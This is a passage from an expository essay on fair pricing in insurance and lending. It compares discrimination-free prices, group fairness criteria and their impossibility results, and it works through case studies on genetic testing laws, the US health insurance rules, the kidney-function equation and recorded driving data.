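These studies give little reason to expect large proxy effects for sex in conventional portfolios. They are weaker evidence about ethnicity, which only one of them examined, and about models with far more features. Abootalebi and her co-authors chose simple models to make their results easy to interpret, and a more flexible model might find combinations of features that predict sex more accurately.

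### Collecting a feature in order to refuse it

An insurer needs to know what men and women each cost before it can average their prices, so it has to record the feature that it may not use, which Aseervatham and his co-authors call ironic. The European Commission's guidelines let insurers record sex, but few insurers know their customers' religion or sexual orientation. Customers may find questions about these intrusive and answer untruthfully. Lindholm and colleagues add that collecting the data, or testing how well a protected feature predicts claims, could be open to legal challenge.

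The insurer needs the protected feature to estimate μ(x, d) from past customers, but the formula then uses only a new customer's permitted features. The insurer also does not need the feature for every past customer. The 2026 paper by Lindholm and colleagues describes a neural network they introduced in 2024, which learns to predict both claims and the protected feature from a portfolio in which only some records include that feature. An insurer could therefore ask just a sample of its customers, though the estimates may be wrong if the people who answer differ from those who refuse.

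Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, cite a 2024 method by Gabric and colleagues for insurers that have no data on the protected feature. Their own work covers policies that last for decades. The price of long-term care insurance depends on the chances of becoming disabled, recovering and dying, so there is no single claims figure to average. They estimate the rate of each transition with a separate regression, adjust each rate for the protected feature and calculate the premium from the adjusted rates.

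### Less accurate prices and competition

The unawareness price is by definition the most accurate price an insurer can calculate from the permitted features, so any other price based on those features is less accurate. In the smoking example, error is the average squared distance from the best-estimate prices. Compared with charging everyone 0.190, unawareness prices reduce this error by 46%, and the corrected discrimination-free prices reduce it by 24%.

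Competition could make this loss expensive. Under the corrected prices, smokers pay 31.8 towards claims of 36, and non-smokers pay 80.2 towards claims of 76. A rival that only deleted sex from its model could profitably offer non-smokers a price of 0.18 and leave the first insurer with the smokers. An insurer that removed proxies on its own would face the same problem as one that decided alone to protect victims of domestic violence, so the adjustment probably needs a law that binds every insurer.

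On the other hand, a less accurate price can give customers better incentives. If the differences in the table reflect the effect of smoking, quitting reduces expected claims by 0.027 for a woman and 0.007 for a man. A smoker who quits saves 0.053 under unawareness prices, which is more than either reduction, and about 0.017 under discrimination-free prices, which is between the two. People who defend accurate prices as a reward for caution therefore have some reason to prefer discrimination-free prices here.

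### Groups that are small or missing

The formula needs a price for every group at every combination of permitted features. Suppose customer records include the type of college attended, and one type is a girls' college. The data then contain no average cost for men from that college. The insurer could put all the weight on women's prices, but this fails if the records also include a boys' college, which has no women's prices. The insurer can then drop the feature, or assume that the difference between men and women is the same whatever college they attended. Lindholm and colleagues note that nobody could verify this assumption, because there are no men from the girls' college to test it on.

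Very small groups cause a similar problem. The smoking example has only 24 years of cover for men who smoke, with four claims. Two more claims from these men would raise the unawareness price for smokers from 0.229 to 0.242, but the discrimination-free price from 0.200 to 0.246, because it gives them a weight of 55% rather than the 15% they have in the unawareness price. The more clearly a permitted feature reveals the group, the fewer people there are in the rare combinations, and the more the discrimination-free price depends on them.

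The formula does not fix a poor model either. Lindholm and colleagues fitted a simple regression to their simulated health data, and it badly misjudged childbirth costs. The resulting prices met the definition of discrimination-free but were far from the true prices. If a model has learned little about a minority group, averaging its predictions removes the inference about membership but does not correct the errors.

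Protecting several features at once makes the groups smaller still. Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, instead treat a price as fair if it does not respond to a small change in a protected feature. They search for the set of probabilities closest to the real ones under which the price meets this condition. If no set works for all the protected features together, they find one for each feature and combine them. To avoid cross-subsidies, they also require expected losses for each set of permitted features to match those in the original model. When the premium equals expected claims, this requirement brings back the unawareness price, along with its proxies. Because a small change in ethnicity has no obvious meaning, they must replace such categories with a continuous variable before applying the method.

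### Which effects count as legitimate

The discrimination-free price depends on a list of permitted features that someone else has drawn up. If smoking is on the list, customers pay for smoking's own effect on claims, whatever led them to smoke. The formula also treats equal measurements as equivalent, but the same waist-to-hip ratio may indicate a health risk in one sex and not in the other, because men and women typically have different ratios. Lindholm and colleagues suggest putting such measurements on a comparable scale before using them.

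A feature's "own effect" is also less clear than it looks in the formula. Engine power may predict accidents among men partly because men who enjoy speed buy powerful cars. The formula would keep that part of the surcharge, since it does not depend on guessing the driver's sex. Averaging over the sexes does not settle whether it is acceptable to infer a driver's taste for speed from his car and charge him for it.

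The most serious objection concerns permitted features that past injustice has shaped. Suppose segregation pushed Black families into districts with more theft, and residents of every race there face the same risk of theft. A surcharge for those postcodes does not depend on guessing anyone's race, so the discrimination-free price would keep all of it. Lindholm and colleagues say their method does not try to correct historical injustice, although it can remove any further charge that arises because a postcode is a proxy for ethnicity. The surcharge could still be wrong under Hellman's argument about compounding injustice. Someone who accepts her argument would have to take postcodes off the permitted list or judge the insurer by what each group pays.

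## The view that average results across groups should decide

An insurer that removes proxies for race can still charge Black customers more on average, for example because a larger share of them live in districts with high theft. Some people think this result counts against the insurer, whatever features the model uses. They would judge a system that prices, lends or hires by how its decisions affect different groups. Computer scientists call such a requirement a group fairness criterion. Most proposed criteria compare average decisions, error rates or the accuracy of predictions across groups, and a system that meets one will usually fail the others.

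### Parity, error rates and calibration

Let π be the price a customer pays, Y the customer's claims and D the protected feature. Demographic parity requires prices to have the same distribution in every group:

P(π ≤ m | D = d) = P(π ≤ m) for every amount m and every group d.

Under strict demographic parity, knowing a customer's group gives no clue to what that customer pays. For a loan or a job, parity means that the same share of each group succeeds. Boonen and colleagues use a weaker version for insurance, in which only the average prices must match. They also describe conditional demographic parity, which requires equal averages only among people who share certain permitted features, such as annual mileage. If no features are chosen, this is ordinary parity. If every permitted feature is chosen, an insurer can comply just by leaving out the protected one.

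Equal error rates are easiest to define for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a lender's model labels some applicants high-risk. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would default and Ŷ = 1 for a high-risk label. For any two groups a and b, the criterion requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, D = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, D = b) and

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, D = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, D = b).

The first line sets false positive rates equal, so the model must mistake the same share of good borrowers for defaulters in each group. The second sets false negative rates equal, so the model must miss the same share of defaulters in each group.

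The equivalent for insurance is that customers who turn out to have the same claims pay the same prices on average, whatever their group. This is an odd standard for insurers. Two drivers with the same risk should pay the same premium even if only one of them crashes. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, argues with his co-author Michele Loi that neither demographic parity nor equal error rates is an appropriate standard for premiums. According to a commentary on their work, *Algorithmic Fairness, Risk, and the Dominant Protective Agency* (2023), they consider calibration morally defensible for insurers. Calibration requires

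E[Y | π = p, D = a] = E[Y | π = p, D = b] for every price p.

In other words, people who pay the same premium receive the same payout on average, whichever group they belong to. A stronger version also requires both sides to equal p, so that each group's premiums cover its claims at every price.

### Equal averages in the smoking example

Under the discrimination-free prices in the smoking example, 0.200 for smokers and 0.184 for non-smokers, women still pay more on average:

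women: 0.200 × 50.4% + 0.184 × 49.6% = 0.192

men: 0.200 × 7.4% + 0.184 × 92.6% = 0.185.

The gap exists because half of the women smoke and only 7% of the men do. As long as the price depends only on smoking, the gap between the averages is 43% of the smoking surcharge, because the smoking rates differ by 43 percentage points. The only way to close it is then to remove the surcharge, so that smokers and non-smokers all pay 0.190. An insurer that wants equal averages and a surcharge of 0.016 has to charge different prices to men and women with the same smoking status.

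| | Discrimination-free | One price | Equal averages with a surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who smokes | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.198 |
| Man who smokes | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.205 |
| Woman who does not smoke | 0.184 | 0.190 | 0.182 |
| Man who does not smoke | 0.184 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Average for women | 0.192 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Average for men | 0.185 | 0.190 | 0.190 |

In the last column, a man pays about 0.007 more than a woman with the same habits, even though men claim less. No insurer in the EU could legally charge these prices. They do not even meet the strict definition of demographic parity, because only the average prices for men and women match.

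Calibration has the opposite effect on prices. In this example, women claim more than men, both overall and among smokers, so neither a single price for everybody nor a common price for smokers is calibrated. An insurer can achieve calibration only by charging men and women different prices, as best-estimate pricing does, and women then pay about 42% more than men on average. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* notes more generally that a calibrated premium almost always depends on the protected feature and so conflicts with a ban on using it. The paper recommends calibration for sensitive features that insurers may use but might have to justify, such as disability. Although calibration is a test of results, it mostly supports the view that insurers should use every predictive feature.

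### Removing proxies without equalising averages

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, who proposed the discrimination-free price, show in *What is fair?* (2024) that avoiding proxy discrimination does not guarantee demographic parity, nor the reverse. By their definition, a pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if its prices would stay the same in any portfolio that differed only in how the protected and permitted features were related. Whether prices meet demographic parity depends on how those features are related in the insurer's own portfolio.

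In one example, expected claims depend only on age, so sex cannot affect the price, even through a proxy. But men pay more on average because the men in the portfolio have an average age of 45, compared with 35 for the women.

The opposite case is more surprising. This example uses invented figures but follows the structure of a counterexample in the same paper. Suppose men's expected claims are 100 higher than those of women with the same car, and automatic braking reduces anyone's expected claims by 60. Half of the customers have automatic braking. Men make up 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who do not.

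| | Women's expected claims | Men's expected claims | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 340 | 440 | 420 | 390 |
| Without automatic braking | 400 | 500 | 420 | 450 |

An insurer that ignores sex charges everyone 420, which achieves demographic parity. The prices are equal only because automatic braking acts as a proxy for being a man, and this proxy effect exactly cancels the discount of 60 for safer cars. Without the proxy effect, the average price is 402 for men and 438 for women. Equal prices hid the proxy discrimination, and removing it makes women pay more than men on average, although their expected claims are lower.

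Lindholm and colleagues construct prices that meet all three group criteria while using a protected feature directly. They also examine two ways to force prices into parity. One is to change customers' data before calculating prices. With the ages above, an insurer could add five years to every woman's age and subtract five from every man's, so that a woman of 35 and a man of 45 both count as 40 and pay the same. But a man and a woman who are both 40 would then pay different prices because of their sex. An insurer with different customers would also need a different adjustment, which would be hard to justify to the public.

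Alternatively, the insurer can adjust the prices after calculating them. In the paper's example, women of 30 have high expected costs because of pregnancy, and women of 50 have equally high costs because of age. The adjustment gives both the same discount, although only the younger women's costs are related to their sex.

Other methods share these difficulties. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) notes that the most accurate prediction that satisfies parity typically requires an adjustment based on group membership.

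### Treating similar people similarly

The 40-year-old who pays more than another 40-year-old has a complaint about individual fairness, the requirement that people who are alike in the relevant respects be treated alike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave this idea its standard mathematical form. A decision rule M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 measures how different two people are for the task in question. The rule is fair if every pair of people satisfies

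D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart their probabilities are. If two loan applicants are at a distance of 0.1, for example, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points.

Individual fairness depends almost entirely on the choice of distance. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the distance or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They call justifying it one of the most challenging parts of their approach. For insurance, Boonen and colleagues suggest comparing people by their expected claims. By that measure, a woman who smokes differs from a man who smokes, so they may pay different prices. If the distance counts only permitted features, and sex is not one of them, the two are identical and must pay the same. Choosing the distance therefore decides whether to refuse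 sex as a factor, so individual fairness cannot settle that question.

Dwork and colleagues also showed that treating similar people similarly brings two groups close to demographic parity when the groups are alike. They measured the difference between groups as the smallest average change per person that would make one group match the other. This average is also the largest gap in approval rates that an individually fair rule can produce. In the smoking example, 43% of the women would have to become non-smokers for women to match men. If the distance between smokers and non-smokers is 0.1, the average change is 0.043, so the approval rates can differ by at most 4.3 percentage points.

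Parity and individual fairness conflict when the groups are very different. Suppose nearly all members of a minority and some members of the majority have low credit scores, and a lender advertises its better loans to people with high scores. Parity requires the minority to see the better offer as often as the majority does. Individual fairness then requires the lender to treat low-scoring members of the majority like the minority. As a result, everyone has the same chance of seeing the offer, regardless of score.

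Dwork and her co-authors propose keeping individual fairness within each group but relaxing it between groups. The lender matches each member of the minority with members of the majority, as closely as it can while covering the majority evenly, and then treats each person in the minority like their matches. The researchers call this "fair affirmative action". It achieves parity, and similar people within the minority still receive similar treatment, but the lender has to know who belongs to which group.

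### Why the criteria cannot all hold

A dispute about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, prompted much of the research on conflicts between group fairness criteria. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. The tool's developer replied that Black and white defendants with high-risk scores were equally likely to reoffend.

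Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be correct. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV the share of those labelled high-risk who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. They are related by

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, as long as the tool makes some false positives.

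A hypothetical lender shows why. It has 100 applicants in group A, of whom 50 would default, and 100 in group B, of whom 20 would default. In both groups, its model labels as high-risk 60% of the people who would default, and 75% of the people it labels high-risk would default.

| | Would default | Labelled high-risk | Of these, good borrowers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 / 50 = 20% |
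| Group B | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 / 80 = 5% |

A high-risk label indicates the same risk in both groups, but a good borrower in group A is four times as likely to receive one. If the lender charges everyone with that label 1,000 more, good borrowers in group A pay 200 more on average, and good borrowers in group B pay 50 more. Chouldechova proves that under a simple policy like this, the gap in penalties is proportional to the gap in the rates of high-risk labels.

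In the Florida data on COMPAS, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. At those rates, if both groups had equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

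Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about three conditions for models that give each person a probability. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 default. The average score of people who would default must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who would repay. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the two groups default at the same rate.

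A short calculation explains the result. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its default rate p. If defaulters have an average score of s₁ in both groups and repayers have an average of s₀, then

p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, so p / (1 − p) = s₀ / (1 − s₁).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must also be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. For the invented lender, if defaulters average 0.6 in both groups, good borrowers must average 0.4 in group A and 0.1 in group B.

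Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can approximately hold only when prediction is nearly perfect or the default rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so replacing the model with loan officers would not help. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, because if each group's premiums cover its claims, the groups can pay the same on average only if they claim the same on average.

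The theorems imply that a law cannot demand every criterion at once, but they do not determine which one to give up, and Kleinberg and his co-authors make no recommendation. The reinsurer PartnerRe (2026) complains that some bills and regulations still list measures that may contradict one another.

### Reasons to compare groups

Both theorems take the groups' default or reoffending rates as given. People who favour demographic parity often begin by asking why those rates differ. If past discrimination left one group poorer, a calibrated model will accurately reflect the consequences in its predictions. A model can also be calibrated even if it uses a crude method, such as judging loan applicants only by their neighbourhood.

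Dwork and colleagues describe a justification for affirmative action based on undeveloped potential. Unequal access to resources may keep some people from developing their potential, so their test scores or qualifications understate it. The best candidates from a disadvantaged group may then be comparable to the best from another group, even if their scores are lower. On this view, equalising results across groups corrects a measurement error. The argument is convincing for a college that wants to find talent, but weaker for an insurer whose estimates of expected claims are already accurate.

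More detailed data do not remove the concern about past injustice. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of devices that record when people drive. Driving at night may predict accidents so well that race adds nothing to the prediction. But if discrimination in hiring and housing has left more Black workers with night shifts and long commutes, charging more for night driving passes the effects of that discrimination on to them through higher premiums.

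Small disadvantages can also accumulate. Suppose members of one group are 80% as likely as other people to get into a good college, 80% as likely to get a good job afterwards, and 80% as likely to get a mortgage after that. Each institution might defend its decisions with accurate predictions, but members of the group are 51% as likely to get all three. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that fair solutions to separate problems do not generally produce a fair society.

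This is a good reason to look at results across institutions, but it does not show that each institution should equalise its own. Where women pay less for car insurance but receive smaller annuities, equalising only car insurance prices would remove women's advantage and leave their disadvantage.

Comparing groups can also expose abuse that individual fairness allows. In the loan advert example, a hostile lender could send everyone with a low credit score an advert designed to drive them away. It would lose nearly all of its minority customers and few of the others. The lender would be treating people with similar scores alike, so only comparing the groups would reveal the pattern.

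### Who pays for equal results

Requiring equal averages can harm members of the group it is meant to help. The rule is intended to stop women paying more, but the half of women who do not smoke pay 0.190 under the single price, up from 0.184 under discrimination-free prices. Women who smoke pay less than before. The insurer can avoid raising prices for non-smoking women by keeping the surcharge for smokers and charging women less than men, but then a man who smokes pays 0.205 although his expected claims are only 0.167.

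Defenders of parity can reply that using sex to correct a disadvantage is different from using it to impose one. This distinction is reasonable where women's higher prices result from injustice, but it is harder to apply to the smoking example, where nothing suggests that they do.

A lender can also equalise error rates by treating the better-off group worse. If the invented lender rejected another 12 good borrowers from group B, both groups would have a false positive rate of 20%, and nobody in group A would be better off. A regulator could instead require the lender to lower group A's rate. But with the same model, the lender would have to approve more applicants it considers risky and would miss more defaulters. Better information about applicants in group A could reduce both kinds of error, so it is a more attractive remedy where it is available.

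Averages also don't show who within a group benefits. Dwork and colleagues describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to choose the best ones. An employer could deliberately select weak candidates, then cite their performance as a reason not to hire from the group again. Their version of affirmative action would prevent this by requiring fair treatment within each group.

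Competition can also undermine the transfer from low-risk to high-risk customers in insurance. Boonen and colleagues point to Irish private health insurance, where everyone on a given plan pays the same price regardless of health. The system depends on a risk equalisation scheme, which compensates insurers whose customers cost more. If that scheme works badly, equal prices within each plan may not make the whole market fair.

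Lindholm and colleagues conclude that demographic parity is not a reasonable requirement for insurers, but that insurers should still monitor differences between groups and try to understand their sources. The arguments from past injustice support this compromise better than they support equal averages everywhere. Averages can't show whether a gap of 0.007 comes from smoking or from segregated housing, so someone has to find the cause before deciding whether to close the gap.

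## The view that the answer depends on the decision and the feature

If a regulator has to find out why two groups pay different prices before deciding whether to act, the answer will vary from case to case. Some lawyers and actuaries think that, in general, no feature is always acceptable or always unacceptable. For example, a doctor may need a patient's sex to interpret a blood test, even if a car insurer should ignore a driver's sex.

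Under American state law, whether an insurer may use a feature already depends on the feature and the kind of insurance. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz surveyed the laws of all 50 states and Washington, D.C., as of 2012 in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, covering nine features and five kinds of insurance. Nine states banned the use of sex in car insurance, and nine banned age. Only Mississippi and Massachusetts banned location in property insurance. They had predicted that every state would ban race in every kind of insurance, but more than half had no such ban for life, health or disability insurance. Nearly every state forbids "unfair discrimination" in general terms, but courts disagree about whether that phrase covers prices that accurately reflect claims.

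### Criteria for deciding

Avraham and his co-authors list 13 considerations for and against restricting a feature, eight about efficiency and five about fairness. Frees and Huang (2021), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, list six. Five questions cover most of what matters in both lists.

One consideration is whether people can do without the product. Frees and Huang observe that many countries treat health insurance as a social good and life insurance as an ordinary purchase, with disability and long-term care insurance somewhere between. High prices do more harm when people need the product. If the law also requires them to buy it, refusing a feature causes less adverse selection.

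Another consideration is whether people choose the feature. Apart from the moral argument about choice, Avraham and colleagues point out that a higher price can make people more careful only if they have some control over the feature and changing it would change their risk. The second condition requires the feature to be a cause of the risk, not just correlated with it. The American Academy of Actuaries' *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation* (2022) defines a cause as something whose change brings about a change in something else.

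It also matters whether using the feature would worsen an old disadvantage. Frees and Huang say this is why pricing by skin colour is worse than pricing by eye colour.

A fourth question is whether the decision-maker could measure the underlying behaviour instead. Avraham and colleagues imagine that recent immigrants have more car accidents only because many of them learned to drive on the left. A surcharge for all recent immigrants would make those who learned on the right pay for accidents caused by those who learned on the left. An insurer could avoid this by asking where people learned to drive.

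In *Zurich Insurance Co. v. Ontario* (1992), Canada's Supreme Court held that an insurer may price by a protected feature if the practice is sound and there is no practical alternative. The case began when a young unmarried man complained to Ontario's human rights commission about his car insurance premium. The insurer won because it had no usable alternative when it set the premium in the early 1980s. An insurer that can record how people drive would find that defence harder to make.

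The last question is whether using the feature helps the person it describes. An accurate diagnosis helps a patient even when the news is bad, but an accurate premium for a high-risk customer only makes that customer pay more. Using the feature can also discourage people from doing something useful. Frees and Huang note that a victim of domestic violence may avoid doctors and the police if insurers can use the resulting records against her.

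### Genetic tests and life insurance

Huntington's disease is a fatal brain disorder caused by a single gene. Each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and nearly everyone with the fully expanded form of the gene develops the disease if they live long enough. A test can therefore predict an early death decades ahead, from a feature the person did not choose. Most genetic tests are far less informative. Frees and Huang thought in 2021 that including the results of these tests would probably not change insurers' prices much, although insurers expect the tests to improve.

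People act on what they learn about their own risk. In 2010 the economist Emily Oster and colleagues found that Americans who carried the Huntington's gene were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. This is clear evidence of adverse selection, but the effect on other customers depends on how many carriers there are and how much cover they buy.

Suppose one person in 5,000 carries such a gene, carriers are five times as likely as others to buy life insurance, and each costs the insurer ten times the average. Carriers are then about one buyer in 1,000, and the common price rises by 0.9%. If each carrier also buys five times as much cover as others, the price rises by about 4.5%. Avraham and colleagues explain that life insurance is exposed to this extra buying because a person can hold several policies that all pay out in full, and can sell a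 policy to an investor, who will pay more for it if the person is likely to die soon.

British policy fits this reasoning. Under an agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers, insurers may ask for only one predictive result, the Huntington's test, and only for life insurance above £500,000. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* review for 2025 reports that insurers have not applied to add another test in over 20 years. In 2023, 93% of life policies were below the limit, according to the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance annual report 2024*, and insurers received three complaints about the use of genetic tests. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that customers are treated well, since some may not know the rules. But if the restriction were costing insurers a lot, they would probably have asked for more exceptions.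 Some respondents to a government consultation wanted to abolish even the Huntington's exception, according to the NHS Genomics Education Programme.

The other three countries have chosen different rules:

| Country | May life insurers use predictive genetic tests? |
|---|---|
| United States | Yes in most states. Florida banned it in 2020 for life and long-term care insurance. |
| United Kingdom | Only for Huntington's disease, and only above £500,000 |
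| Canada | They may not require a test or its results, whatever the size of the policy. |
| Australia | Not since 8 October 2026, unless the customer volunteers a result and its use does no harm to the customer |

In 2017 Canada made it a crime to require a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract. The maximum fine is $1 million, according to Langhorne and Wolf's *Canada's Supreme Court Addresses Genetic Data Privacy in Split Decision*. The law survived a constitutional challenge in 2020 by five votes to four. Torys' *Genetic discrimination* (2020) explains that the judges were deciding whether the federal parliament had the power to pass the law. The ruling therefore does not settle whether the ban is good policy.

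Australia first tried self-regulation. From 2019, its life insurers agreed not to ask for genetic test results for policies below certain limits, including A$500,000 of death cover. A 2023 report from Monash University found this inadequate, and Parliament passed a ban in April 2026. The government's main reason, according to the Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026), was that fear of losing insurance should not stop people from taking tests that save lives. Insurers may not even request a customer's full medical records if they might contain test results, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026). Cueto's *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (2026) reports penalties of up to A$1.65 million.

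Insurers in Britain, Canada and Australia can still consider family history, which is a strong proxy for a Huntington's result. Australia's exception for favourable test results could make that proxy stronger. Suppose 100 people each have a parent with the disease, and 50 of them carry the gene. If 20 take the test, about 10 will learn that they are clear. If those 10 tell their insurers, the remaining 90 include all 50 carriers, so the chance of carrying the gene in that group rises from 50% to 56%. If everyone took the test and all those who were clear told their insurers, everyone who stayed silent would be a carrier. An insurer could then price by family history and reach nearly the same result as if it had seen the tests.

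A law could prevent this by also banning insurers from using favourable results, but people who have tested clear would then keep paying higher premiums for a disease they will not get. Many respondents to the British consultation wanted insurers to accept favourable results, because lower premiums might encourage people to take the test.

### Health insurance and the rules around it

A 2008 federal law bars American health insurers from using genetic information, so they cannot charge more or refuse cover because of test results or family medical history. The same gene can therefore raise the price of an American's life insurance but not their health insurance. The case-by-case view treats this as consistent because people need medical care more than life insurance.

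The Affordable Care Act of 2010 went much further. Since 2014, insurers selling to individuals and small employers have not been allowed to refuse people or charge them more because they are ill. They can vary the price only by age, location, tobacco use and the number of people covered, so they can no longer charge women more than men, as they often did before.

The law lets insurers price by age, but they may charge the oldest adults at most three times as much as the youngest. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of 21-year-olds, who are expected to cost it 2,000 each a year, and 64-year-olds, who are expected to cost 10,000. Under the limit, it can cover its costs by charging them 3,000 and 9,000. The younger customers then pay 50% more than their expected cost, but they would pay three times that cost under a single price of 6,000. Insurers may also charge tobacco users up to 50%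 more than other people of the same age. Choice seems to have mattered to Congress here, since smoking is the only habit it let insurers consider when setting prices.

These limits would be hard to sustain on their own. If an insurer must accept everyone at a price that ignores their health, a healthy person can save money by waiting until they fall ill to buy insurance. Congress therefore restricted when people can sign up, fined those who went without insurance, and subsidised people on low and middle incomes. The subsidies cap the share of income these customers pay for a standard plan, so the government covers much of any price increase.

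Congress cut the fine to zero starting in 2019, but the market did not collapse. About 11 million people signed up through the public marketplaces for 2019 and about 24 million for 2025, after Congress had made the subsidies more generous. That increase expired at the end of 2025. Subsidies therefore seem able to achieve much of what a mandate does, though at a high cost to taxpayers.

Adverse selection can also arise when everybody has insurance but can choose between plans. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz, in *Towards a Universal Framework for Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws*, give the example of Harvard University, which offered its staff a generous plan and a more basic one. Less healthy employees chose the generous plan, which drove up its price until the plan failed. A decision to ignore health therefore also requires rules about what insurers may sell.

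### Race and sex in the kidney equation

Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles produce and the kidneys remove. A high level usually means that the kidneys are failing, but a muscular person with healthy kidneys can also have one. From 2009, many American laboratories used an equation that adjusted for age and sex, and raised the estimate by 15.9% if the patient was Black. In the studies behind the equation, Black participants had better kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. Researchers often attributed the difference to muscle, but the evidence for this was poor.

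In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. For patients whose creatinine is above a reference level, it is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / k)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age,

where k is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and women's results are then raised by 1.2%. The result is in millilitres of blood filtered per minute, for a standard body size. The table compares the two equations for patients aged 50 with a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre.

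| Patient | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Black man | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Other man | 18.6 | 19.7 |
| Black woman | 16.2 | 14.8 |
| Other woman | 14.0 | 14.8 |

American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. Under the old equation, the Black man in the table would not have qualified, although another man with the same blood test result would. From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. By early 2024, more than 14,000 of them had gained time, about two years on average. Donated kidneys are scarce, so when one patient moves up the list, others move down. In this respect, the change is more like a cross-subsidy than an ordinary diagnosis is.

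The new equation's typical error is about as large as the old one's for Black patients, but in the opposite direction, and it is larger for other patients. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, compared both equations' estimates with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation overestimated function by a median of 3.7 for Black participants and 0.5 for others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 for Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 for others. A low estimate can bring earlier treatment, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose or turn down a willing kidney donor.

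Sex stayed in the equation because women on average have less muscle than men, so the same creatinine level indicates worse kidney function in a woman. In the table, the new estimate for women is about 25% below the estimate for men. An equation that ignored sex would make many women's kidneys look healthier than they are and could delay their treatment. Race is a much less reliable guide to a person's body, and the old race adjustment made some members of a disadvantaged group wait longer for transplants.

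This explanation uses sex as a stand-in for muscle, so it is weaker for a very muscular woman or a frail man. A second blood marker, cystatin C, depends less on muscle. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using both markers, without race, was more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between Black and other participants. When a hospital can afford the second test, adding it is better than using race or only removing race from the equation.

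### Recorded driving instead of sex

Car insurers can now use a device or phone app to record how far, when and how someone drives. Car insurance is usually compulsory and people don't choose their sex, so the case for refusing to use sex in pricing depends largely on whether these records can replace it.

Frees and Huang think they can, and cite a 2016 study of young drivers by Mercedes Ayuso, Montserrat Guillén and Ana María Pérez-Marín. In that study, sex helped to predict how soon a driver would cause a first accident, but it no longer had a significant effect once the researchers included the average distance driven per day. A 2018 study of young Belgian drivers by Roel Verbelen and colleagues, which also used time of day and road type, likewise found that sex became redundant.

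Both studies followed people who had accepted a recording device, and they may differ from people who refuse one. Distance also cannot fully explain the difference in risk between the sexes, since American teenage boys have more fatal crashes per mile than girls. An insurer that cares about severe accidents would probably need data on speed as well. For new drivers, who have no record, it could set the first premium without using sex. In *Anti-discrimination insurance pricing*, Huang and Xin (2022) tested several ways of removing the influence of sex from prices in a French car insurance portfolio and found only limited adverse selection.

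The main drawback of recording is the loss of privacy. Location data can reveal a driver's place of worship or visits to a clinic, so an insurer that collects them to avoid pricing by sex may learn about other protected features. Frees and Huang recall how the American retailer Target worked out from shopping data which customers were pregnant and sent them coupons for baby products. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' locations, sometimes every three seconds, and selling the data without proper consent. Some of the data reached insurers, which used them to set prices and refuse cover.

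Insurers often make recording voluntary and offer a discount to those who agree. This only partly protects privacy because, as with genetic tests, if most careful drivers accept, those who refuse are riskier on average and their price goes up. A careful driver who refuses for the sake of privacy then pays more. An insurer could reduce the intrusion by having the device calculate a score and send only that and the distance driven, but the driver would find it harder to challenge a mistake.

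A ban does not always lead to better measurement either. Avraham and colleagues suggest that insurers forbidden to use age might start measuring experience and attentiveness directly, but concede that insurers might instead use a cruder substitute, such as postcode.

### A list without weights

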